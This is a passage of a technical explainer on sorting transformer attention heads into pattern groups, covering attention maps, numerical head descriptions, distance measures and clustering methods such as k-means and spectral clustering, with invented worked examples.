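# Clustering attention heads into pattern groups, and what the groups say about accuracy and training

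## Attention heads, attention maps and the first pattern types

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, by mixing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use it, as do many models of speech, images and proteins. The mixing happens in attention heads, small units that run in parallel and set how much information each position takes from every other. A model contains tens to thousands of heads. Plots of their behaviour fall into a few recurring shapes, and since about 2018 researchers have used these shapes to sort heads into pattern groups, partly to find out which heads a model can do without and partly to follow how heads form during training.

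### From tokens to an attention map

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a small feed-forward network, and outputs a revised vector for each token.

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the vector of token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$ is a score for how much token $i$ should take from token $j$. A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

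$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because long vectors tend to give large dot products, which they suspected would make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from. The softmax turns scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the result by one more matrix.

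Much of the early work on head patterns concerns BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT-base has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and BERT-large has 384 (24 layers of 16). Both are small and old by 2026 standards. For more recent models, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) counts 272 heads in Gemma-3-4B, 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-4B.

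The attention weights of one head on one input form a square table called the attention map, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. Each row sums to one. Column totals vary, and a large total means that many tokens attend to that column's token.

### Four shapes on five tokens

Suppose BERT receives two one-word sentences, "Hello" and "Goodbye". The input also includes special tokens, which are markers with no meaning of their own. [CLS] goes at the start of every input and [SEP] goes after each sentence, making five tokens in total. The weights below are invented, but the shapes are real.

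In a diagonal map, tokens attend mostly to themselves or to near neighbours:

| | [CLS] | Hello | [SEP] | Goodbye | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hello | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| [SEP] | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Goodbye | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| [SEP] | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

A vertical map has one or more heavy columns, because most tokens attend to the same few. In BERT these are mainly the special tokens:

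| | [CLS] | Hello | [SEP] | Goodbye | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Hello | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| [SEP] | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Goodbye | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| [SEP] | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

A dense map spreads attention widely, so that every weight is close to $1/L$, here 0.20:

| | [CLS] | Hello | [SEP] | Goodbye | [SEP] |
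|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Hello | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| [SEP] | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Goodbye | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| [SEP] | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In a block map, tokens attend within their own sentence, which puts squares of high weight along the diagonal:

| | [CLS] | Hello | [SEP] | Goodbye | [SEP] |
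|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hello | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| [SEP] | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Goodbye | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| [SEP] | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Real maps are messier, and many combine two shapes, for instance a diagonal crossed by a stripe or two.

### Attending both ways, or only backwards

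All four tables assume that a token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, as in BERT. Models that generate text one token at a time, including GPT and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models above, let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They do this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes every weight above the map's diagonal zero. The first row therefore has a single nonzero weight of 1. In a perfectly dense map, the second row has two weights of ½, the third has three of ⅓, and so on.

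The rule also affects where vertical stripes fall. Only the first tokens are visible to the entire sequence, which is why, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the stripe in such models is usually at the very start. Researchers call a token that collects attention in this way an attention sink. Full stops and line breaks often become sinks too.

In *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose how the same formula can produce both stripes and diagonals. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which encode position by rotating queries and keys through an angle proportional to their place in the text. If a head's query barely changes from one token to the next, and slowly rotating components dominate the score, each row of the map resembles the row above it, so the same columns stay heavy and form vertical stripes. If neighbouring keys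 are also alike, the score depends mostly on the distance between two tokens, which produces diagonals because that distance is constant along each one. Where queries change sharply from token to token, attention shifts irregularly between positions and the map looks random. Yang and colleagues associate this pattern with heads that retrieve relevant material from anywhere in the context.

### Training, pruning and the standard datasets

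BERT's training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of a particular task. It adjusts all the weights, including those that produce the attention maps, but takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, whereas pretraining took four days. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model bases its answer on the final vector of [CLS].

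Pruning means removing a head's contribution to see what the model loses, or to make the model smaller. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model. This lowered its BLEU score, which compares translations with human ones, by only 0.15. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, set a head's attention weights to zero, so that it outputs nothing. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, instead used uniform substitution, which replaces every weight with $1/L$, where $L$ is the input length. This is gentler in one respect, because the head still passes on an average of the whole input.

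Experiments of this kind take their inputs and accuracy scores from standard datasets. SQuAD, by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), has more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, each with a segment of the accompanying passage as its answer. Four others belong to a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled in *GLUE* (2018):

- MNLI has 393,000 training pairs of sentences and asks whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.
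- MRPC asks whether two sentences from online news mean the same, and has only 3,700 training pairs.
- QQP asks the same about 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.
- SST-2 has 67,000 training examples from film reviews, which a model must sort into positive and negative.

ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled pictures, is the usual choice for images. An annual contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), made a subset of it the common benchmark. The subset has 1,000 categories and, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), about 1.2 million images.

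### How the types got their names

People made the first lists of pattern types by looking at attention maps. In *Deconstructing BERT*, Vig (2019) adapted a visualisation tool to BERT-base and picked out six patterns, each illustrated with one head on one pair of sentences. Three concern position or special tokens: attention to the next word, to the previous word, and to [CLS] or [SEP]. The others concern meaning, such as attention to identical or related words. Vig compared such maps to Rorschach tests and called some of the patterns "somewhat subjective".

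Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the same behaviour in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT-base and averaged the attention of each of its 144 heads over the passages. Four heads gave more than half their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Few heads attended much to the current token. Some heads, especially in the lowest layers, attended very broadly, with at most a tenth of their attention on any one token.

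A surprising amount of attention went to special tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP], which would have received about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. The favoured target also changed with depth, from [CLS] in early layers to [SEP] in the middle and to full stops and commas near the top. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply to the current word, because its weights must sum to one and the attention has to go somewhere harmless. For example, in one head the direct objects of verbs attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. The gradients are consistent with this explanation, since changing the attention to [SEP] had very little effect on BERT's predictions from layer 5 upward. Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] gathers a summary of its segment for other heads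 to use, because [SEP] itself attended almost entirely to [SEP] tokens and so gathered very little.

Kovaleva and colleagues turned the informal types into a classification. They inspected maps from BERT-base, before and after fine-tuning, and settled on five classes:

- Vertical, mainly attention to [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal, attention to the previous or following token.
- Vertical plus diagonal, a mixture of the two.
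- Block, attention within each sentence when the input has two.
- Heterogeneous, maps that vary with the input and have no distinct structure.

They then labelled about 400 maps from fine-tuned models by hand. Vertical maps made up 30% of the sample. They used these labels to train a convolutional network, a type long standard for recognising images, with eight convolutional layers. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the annotated maps (F1 combines the share of the network's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect). Finally, they used it to classify maps from up to 1,000 validation examples for each of seven GLUE tasks.

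Kovaleva and colleagues wanted to estimate how many heads might carry linguistic information, which they expected to find in the heterogeneous class. That class made up 32% of maps on MRPC and 61% on QQP. They present these figures as rough upper bounds, which seems right, since lacking a simple shape is no evidence of grammar. A simple shape is also weak evidence that a head lacks linguistic information. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates had diagonal maps. Such words are often adjacent in English, so the shape alone cannot distinguish a grammatical link from adjacency. The vertical class was easier to interpret. They had thought that some stripes might fall on nouns, verbs or negations, but nearly all fell on [CLS] and [SEP].

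### Why hand labels were not enough

Guan and colleagues called the earlier rules and annotations "not scalable and error-prone". Labelling by hand is hard to scale because 384 heads on 1,000 inputs produce 384,000 maps, and people had labelled only about 400. A classifier can label the rest, but it copies its annotators' judgement and adds its own mistakes, and a different kind of model may well need new labels.

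Another problem is that Kovaleva and colleagues labelled single maps, each from one head on one input, whereas pruning and most questions about training concern the whole head. They also fixed the list of classes in advance. The heterogeneous class takes any map that fits no other class, which makes the list complete by definition, but the broad, even attention that Clark and colleagues had measured has no class of its own. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) compares three of the early classifications, no two of which agree, and warns that published attention pictures are often cherry-picked.

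Clark and colleagues had already compared heads without labels, by computing how much the attention of each pair differed. They plotted the heads as points on a plane, with similar heads close together, and saw several clear clusters, often of heads from the same layer. But they found the clusters by eye and explained them with the behaviours they had already measured. Guan and colleagues used an algorithm to group the heads. They averaged each head's attention over many inputs into a short list of numbers describing how far away it attends, then clustered the heads of BERT-large on those numbers. The procedure needs no labelled maps, assigns each head to one group, and could in principle be applied to any model with attention heads. People still have to look at the groups and name them.

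Researchers still sort attention heads by eye. In 2026, Sok and colleagues described the heads of Gemma-3-4B using four types they identified from plots (first-token sink, diagonal, uniform and random), and left a more rigorous check to future work. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* notes that many interpretability papers still rely on manual inspection of maps. The concern that fixed lists miss patterns has also proved justified. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several recurring patterns that its authors had not seen documented before. A classifier trained on five classes would have had to assign each of these patterns to one of the five.

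## How an attention head is described by numbers

A clustering algorithm needs either a list of numbers for each head or a distance between every two heads. Raw attention maps are awkward for both purposes because their size depends on the input's length. The same head produces a map of 90,000 weights for a 300-token input and 40,000 for a 200-token input, so there is no obvious way to average the two cell by cell. Researchers therefore reduce the maps first. They do this in many ways, and two heads that look alike in one description can look unrelated in another.

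### The distance feature

Guan and colleagues describe a head with 21 numbers. Four of them give the share of attention that goes to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, the tokens on which BERT's vertical stripes usually fall. One gives the share that tokens pay to themselves. The other 16 record how far away the rest of the attention goes. For an input of $L$ tokens, Guan and colleagues divide the possible distances into $N = 16$ windows, each $w = L/N$ tokens wide. In slightly simplified notation, the value of window $i$ (from 0 to 15) is

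$$F_i = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{s} \;\; \sum_{iw \,\le\, t \,\le\, (i+1)w} \alpha_{s,\,s \pm t}$$

Here $\alpha_{s,\,s \pm t}$ stands for the attention from token $s$ to the tokens $t$ places before and after it. The inner sum adds up the attention from token $s$ to tokens within the window, and the outer sum averages this over all attending tokens. In a 160-token input, each window covers ten distances. The windows widen with input length, so every input gives 21 numbers and these can be averaged across inputs. Guan and colleagues fed 1,000 random SQuAD inputs to a BERT-large model fine-tuned on that dataset and averaged each head's numbers over all of them.

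The printed formula does not quite match the paper's description, in which special-token attention and window attention never overlap and each token's shares add up to one. At $t = 0$ the formula includes the token itself, so the first window counts self-attention, which is also a separate feature. Neighbouring windows also overlap at their border, because each inner sum includes the distance at which the next one starts. The example below follows the description and counts every weight once.

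### An eight-token example

The text "Dogs bark, cats purr." becomes eight tokens once BERT's software adds [CLS] and [SEP]. With four windows instead of 16, each window covers two distances: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. Suppose a head has the following map, again with invented weights. Empty cells have weights too small to matter.

| | [CLS] | Dogs | bark | comma | cats | purr | stop | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
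| [CLS] | 0.2 | | | | | 0.4 | | 0.4 |
| Dogs | | 0.2 | 0.4 | | | | | 0.4 |
| bark | | 0.4 | 0.2 | | | | | 0.4 |
| comma | | | 0.4 | 0.2 | | | | 0.4 |
| cats | | 0.4 | | | 0.2 | | | 0.4 |
| purr | | | 0.4 | | | 0.2 | | 0.4 |
| stop | | | | | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| [SEP] | | 0.4 | | | | | | 0.6 |

Attention to a special token counts only towards that token's feature, even when the token is attending to itself. So only the four words contribute to the self-attention feature.

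| Feature | Weights that count towards it | Sum | Sum ÷ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 from itself | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| [SEP] | 0.4 from seven tokens, 0.6 from itself | 3.4 | 0.425 |
| Comma | 0.2 from itself | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Full stop | 0.2 from itself | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Self | 0.2 from each of the four words | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| Distances 0–1, without self | Dogs to bark, bark to Dogs, comma to bark, stop to purr | 1.6 | 0.200 |
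| Distances 2–3 | cats to Dogs, purr to bark | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| Distances 4–5 | [CLS] to purr | 0.4 | 0.050 |
| Distances 6–7 | [SEP] to Dogs | 0.4 | 0.050 |

The nine numbers add up to 1. If the first window also included the words' self-attention, as in the printed formula, its value would be 0.3 and the total would be 1.1.

The vector shows that this head attends strongly to [SEP] and moderately to close neighbours. It does not show that "cats" attends to "Dogs" and "purr" to "bark", which a linguist might find most interesting about the map. Attention between any two words three places apart would have given the same numbers. The ± sign also merges left and right, so a head that attends to the previous token gets almost the same vector as one that attends to the next. In a 160-token input, the first window groups the adjacent word with a word nine places away. Averaging over inputs removes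 more detail, since a head that is diagonal on half the inputs and vertical on the other half gets the same vector as one that is always an even mixture.

A text has many more pairs of tokens that are close together than far apart, so perfectly even attention does not fill the windows evenly. Leaving special tokens aside, window $i$ of a long input receives about $(2N - 2i - 1)/N^2$ of the attention. With 16 windows, the nearest receives 12% and the farthest 0.4%. So when Guan and colleagues report that dense heads have high values in the long-range windows, "high" must mean high compared with other heads.

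### Distances between pairs of heads

Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, computed no features and compared the maps directly. They ran up to 1,000 examples from each of eight GLUE tasks through BERT-base. For every token, each of the 144 heads has a row of attention weights, and any two of these rows, $p$ and $q$, have a Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$d_{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2 \frac{q_j}{m_j}}, \qquad m_j = \frac{p_j + q_j}{2}$$

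The distance is 0 if the rows are identical and 1 if the two heads attend to entirely different tokens. Bian and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of each input and then over the inputs. The averages for the 10,296 different pairs of heads form a 144-by-144 table, which they call the redundancy matrix because a small entry means that two heads do nearly the same thing.

Unlike the distance feature, this comparison preserves which token each token attends to and in which direction. But it doesn't account for how far apart tokens are. If a head's attention moves from one token to another, the measured difference is the same whether the new target is adjacent or at the far end of the text.

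Three other row-by-row measures (cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures overlap) gave very similar matrices. All four put the first four layers of BERT-base in one cluster, the middle six in another and the last two in a third. Bian and colleagues also tried three measures that compare whole maps. These gave different, less clear groupings, with the middle ten layers close together. Distance correlation measures how different each row of a map is from every other row of that map, then compares these differences with those in the second map. The Procrustes coefficient measures how closely one map can fit the other, and canonical correlation finds combinations of columns that vary together. Roughly, these three measures compare how attention changes from token to token and depend much less on which tokens receive it.

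A simpler way to compare whole maps is to write out each one as a long list of weights and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) averaged this similarity over a fixed set of prompts to match heads between small GPT-style models trained from different random starting points. The measure counts rows with concentrated attention more heavily, whereas a row-by-row average counts all rows equally. When two heads agree perfectly, a row with a single weight of 1 adds 1 to the dot product, while a row spread evenly over ten tokens adds 0.1. Bali and colleagues also found that the similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

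### Three scores for speech heads

The input of a speech model is a sequence of frames, each a short slice of sound. Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, noticed that maps in such models tend to be global (their word for dense), vertical or diagonal, and devised a score for each type. Two of the scores use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is zero when all the weight is on one frame and reaches its maximum, $\log T$, when attention is even over all $T$ frames. If $\alpha_q$ is the row of frame $q$, the scores of a head on one recording are

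$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T} H(\alpha_q), \qquad V = -H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T} \alpha_q\right), \qquad D = -\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{q=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} |q-k|\,\alpha_{qk}$$

and Yang, Liu and Lee average them over a collection of recordings. The global score $G$ is the average entropy of the rows, so it is high when each frame spreads its attention widely. The vertical score $V$ averages the rows first and takes the entropy afterwards. The result is close to zero, its maximum, only if all frames attend to the same few. The diagonal score $D$ is the average distance over which the head attends, as a fraction of the recording's length and with a minus sign.

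Three idealised heads on a recording of eight frames show how the scores behave (using natural logarithms):

| Head | $G$ | $V$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention to all frames | 2.08 | −2.08 | −0.33 |
| Each frame attends to the previous one (the first to itself) | 0 | −1.91 | −0.11 |
| All frames attend to the last one | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |

Each head gets the best score for its own type, but $D$ is higher whenever attention falls close to the diagonal, whatever its pattern. If the stripe in the last row moved from the eighth frame to the fourth, $D$ would improve to −0.25, and a purely vertical head would count as more diagonal than an even one. A sharp diagonal line and a row of blocks can also have the same $D$, and Yang, Liu and Lee found both in their models. The sharp lines always lay to one side of the main diagonal, and they were further from it in models that had learned to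 reconstruct longer stretches of hidden sound.

Yang, Liu and Lee ranked all of a model's heads on each of the three scores and assigned every head to the type for which it ranked highest. They compared ranks instead of values because the scores have different scales. A head's label therefore depends partly on the other heads in the model, and a head with a mixed pattern still gets a single label.

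Comparing raw scores between datasets is also risky, because all three depend on $T$. In *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024) computed them for a model trained on English and one trained on Turkish, using ten recordings in each language. (Their printed formula for $D$ omits the sum over $q$, presumably by mistake.) The average $G$ was 5.56 for English and 4.49 for Turkish, and the average $V$ was −6.92 for English and −5.85 for Turkish. They concluded that the Turkish heads are less global and more vertical, but they also mention that the English recordings were longer. Stretching a pattern by a factor $c$ adds $\log c$ to its entropy, so the observed gap of 1.07 in both averages is what we would expect if the heads had the same shapes in both languages and the English recordings were about 2.9 times as long.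 The averages are therefore poor evidence of any difference between the languages. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would largely remove the dependence on $T$.

### Features built for a particular question

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, did divide by the maximum when they described heads of ESM-3, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. They chose features to study how such models recognise repeated segments. One feature measures how constant the offset is between each token and the token it attends to most. A head that always attends six places back gets a perfect score, whereas the speech score $D$ would penalise it for the distance. Others measure how much a head's attention concentrates on particular amino acids, how much goes to the markers at the two ends of the sequence, and how much the attention map changes when the researchers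 replace one copy of the repeat with similar amino acids. Features that don't come from the map measure how much the head contributes to its layer's output and how strongly it pushes the model towards particular predictions.

Features this varied need a common scale. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) uses eight numbers per head. Most are shares between 0 and 1, but one, a measure of local attention, exceeds 10 for some heads and would outweigh the rest. The paper, like Pomerants and colleagues, therefore rescales every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. Rescaling does not make the features independent. A head that attends to the first token has a large first-token share, a large average distance and little attention to recent tokens, and the eight numbers vary in only about two independent directions. Guan and colleagues' 21 numbers also depend on one another,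 because they share a fixed total. A head that gives 80% of its attention to [SEP] has only 20% left for everything else, so two heads with the same local pattern can differ in every window if their [SEP] shares differ.

One way to avoid this problem is to remove the attention sinks before describing the rest. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) does this for the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, where sinks receive 60% of all attention. It divides the remaining attention among twelve named operations, such as attending to the token itself or to the previous eight tokens. Together the twelve account for 83% of the remaining attention, but for the median head the largest operation accounts for less than a quarter. A one-word label would therefore misdescribe most of these heads, which is a reason to keep the whole list of numbers for as long as possible.

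The descriptions so far work for ordinary inputs. With specially designed inputs, researchers can describe a head by what it responds to. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences built on eight abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA. For each pattern, they recorded each head's average attention to the seven visible elements, which gives 56 numbers per head. Among the 20 heads of Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs best matched human brain recordings, one cluster favours the odd one out (the B) and another favours repeated elements. The distance feature would have missed this, because the odd element can be at any distance. However, the 56 numbers apply only to this task.

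A few recent papers don't use attention maps. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) compares heads by how strongly their query activations vary together from question to question, a method adapted from the study of brain networks. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the heads' learned matrices, for example the output matrix of an early head in GPT-2 small with the query matrix of a later one. This comparison needs no input text. It indicates which heads may pass information to each other, but those heads may have attention maps of different shapes.

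### Image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The main model that Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* has 144 heads and uses 14 × 14 = 196 patches, plus a [CLS] token from which it predicts the image's category. Because the patches form a two-dimensional grid, Li and colleagues describe a head by its average attention from a patch to itself, to the ring of patches around it, to the next ring, and so on, which gives 14 numbers. This is similar to the distance feature, except that they divide each ring's total by the number of patches in the ring, so that even attention gives 14 equal numbers.

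Such a profile does not distinguish a head that attends to the patch above from one that attends to the patch below. To capture patterns like these, Li and colleagues also worked with the full maps. They first set aside the row and column of [CLS], because that token has a different function, leaving 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights per map. They then plotted the maps with t-SNE, a method that represents long lists of numbers as points on a plane, with similar lists close together. The plots did not separate the patterns clearly, and shrinking the maps beforehand hardly helped.

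Li and colleagues succeeded with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. To rebuild a map well, the network has to keep the map's main features in the code. They first binarised the maps, setting the top 1% of weights (about 384, or two per patch) to 1 and all others to 0. They then trained the autoencoder on the maps of all 144 heads for 1,000 images and applied t-SNE to the codes, which now formed obvious clusters. Researchers have since applied a variant, the masked autoencoder, to models that write computer code.

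Each point on Li and colleagues' plot is one head on one image, so the plot also shows how consistent each head is across images. The points for a head that does the same thing for every image form a tight cluster, while those for a head that responds to the image's content are scattered. However, binarising discards the strength of attention. In one first-layer head, every patch attends strongly to itself, which produces a diagonal in the attention map. Li and colleagues found that nearby heads on the plot had the same diagonal, but much fainter and less consistent from image to image. The result must be even less reliable for a dense head, because its weights are nearly equal and selecting the top 1% is close to arbitrary.

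In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) ran 50,000 ImageNet images through a small version of DINOv2 with 72 heads. For each head and image, they recorded only the largest weight that [CLS] gives to any patch, which discards the shape of the attention map. Each head thus has a list of 50,000 numbers, and the similarity of two heads is the Pearson correlation of their lists. The correlation is high if the two heads concentrate their attention in the same images and spread it out in the same images.

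The two heads could have a correlation of 1 even if they attend to different patches, such as a dog's head and the grass behind it. The overall level doesn't affect the correlation either. The method can reveal that distant parts of a model behave similarly. For example, Książek and colleagues found that one head in the last layer resembles heads in much earlier layers more than it resembles its neighbours.

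### The same head with different neighbours

How much the description matters is easiest to see with three simple heads on "Dogs bark, cats purr." In the first, every token attends to the previous token, and [CLS] to itself. In the second, every token attends to the next token, and [SEP] to itself. In the third, every token attends to [SEP]. The table gives the distance from the next-token head to each of the other two:

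| Distance from the next-token head to | the previous-token head | the [SEP] head |
|---|---|---|
| Distance feature, four windows (Euclidean distance) | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over tokens | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| One minus the distance correlation of the maps | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The distance feature groups the next-token head with the previous-token head, because both attend one place away. The Jensen-Shannon distance puts the next-token head closer to the [SEP] head. Those two heads have the same target for two of the eight tokens, the full stop and [SEP] itself, while the next-token and previous-token heads have the same target for none. Distance correlation also groups the next-token and previous-token heads, but because almost every token in them has its own target, while all tokens in the [SEP] head share one. (The [SEP] head's rows are identical, and by convention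 the correlation is then zero.) The very short text exaggerates the Jensen-Shannon result. In a long text, the distance of 0.75 between the next-token and [SEP] heads would rise almost to 1, and all three heads would be about equally far apart.

The problem also arises with real models. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) clusters the heads of BERT-base, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B by Jensen-Shannon distance, both with and without the attention sink. The two groupings barely agreed, scoring between 0.01 and 0.05 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In BERT-base, the most prominent group with the sink included was a block of 68 heads that attend to [SEP], and only about half of that group remained when the sink was excluded. Both choices are valid. Including the sink helps to find heads that are mostly idle,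 but makes it harder to compare what heads do with the rest of their attention.

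## How heads are grouped and how firm the groups are

Once every head has a list of numbers, or every pair of heads has a distance, an algorithm can sort the heads into groups. Most such algorithms return as many groups as the researcher requests, even when the data have no real groups. They also usually put each head in exactly one group. Before relying on the result, researchers should check whether the groups are really separate and whether one group per head is enough.

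### K-means

Guan and colleagues used k-means. It treats a head with 21 numbers as a point in a 21-dimensional space and looks for $k$ centres that lie close to the points. If $x_i$ is the point for head $i$ and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the centres, k-means tries to make the average squared distance from each of the $n$ heads to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{m=1,\dots,k} \lVert x_i - c_m \rVert^2$$

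The procedure, as von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, describes it, starts from an initial set of centres and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Suppose we have five heads and only two features, the shares of attention that go to special tokens and to nearby tokens. Head A has the values (0.8, 0.1), B (0.6, 0.2), C (0.5, 0.3), D (0.1, 0.8) and E (0.2, 0.6). We ask for two clusters and happen to start with A and B as the centres.

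| Round | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | New centre 1 | New centre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E | (0.80, 0.10) | (0.35, 0.48) |
| 2 | A, B | C, D, E | (0.70, 0.15) | (0.27, 0.57) |
| 3 | A, B, C | D, E | (0.63, 0.20) | (0.15, 0.70) |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Here it recovered from a bad start, but it doesn't always. Neither step can increase $Q$, so the algorithm must eventually stop, but it may stop at a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a very different set of centres would give a lower $Q$. Software therefore usually tries several starts and keeps the result with the lowest $Q$.

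Squaring the distances gives features that vary widely a lot of influence. If two heads differ by 0.6 in their [SEP] share and by 0.05 in a long-range window, the [SEP] share contributes 144 times as much to the squared distance as the window does. Guan and colleagues mention no rescaling, so attention to special tokens probably had a large influence on their clusters.

### Spectral clustering

K-means needs coordinates, because it has to compute means. Bian and colleagues had only a table of distances between heads, so they used spectral clustering, which turns such a table into coordinates first. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives the steps. We treat the heads as a network in which the link between heads $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ that is large when they are similar. We put the weights in a matrix $W$, and the total weight of each head's links on the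 diagonal of a matrix $D$. The difference $L = D - W$ is the graph Laplacian. For any list $f$ that gives one number to each head,

$$f^\top L f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

This is small when strongly linked heads have similar numbers. The lists that make it smallest, while still differing from one another, are the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. The algorithm computes the first $k$ of them, which gives each head $k$ numbers, and runs k-means on these numbers. In the ideal case, the network consists of $k$ pieces with no links between them. Then exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero, all heads in a piece have the same $k$ numbers, and k-means can easily separate the pieces.

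Bian and colleagues wanted to prune BERT-base by keeping one representative head per cluster, so they set the number of clusters, $k$, to the number of heads they wanted to keep rather than trying to find the true number of clusters. To remove 75% of the 144 heads, for example, they would make 36 clusters.

### Why four groups

Guan and colleagues wanted the number of clusters to reflect the data. They plotted the 384 heads of BERT-large with t-SNE and saw four clusters. They then ran k-means with $k = 4$ and coloured each head in the plot by its assigned cluster.

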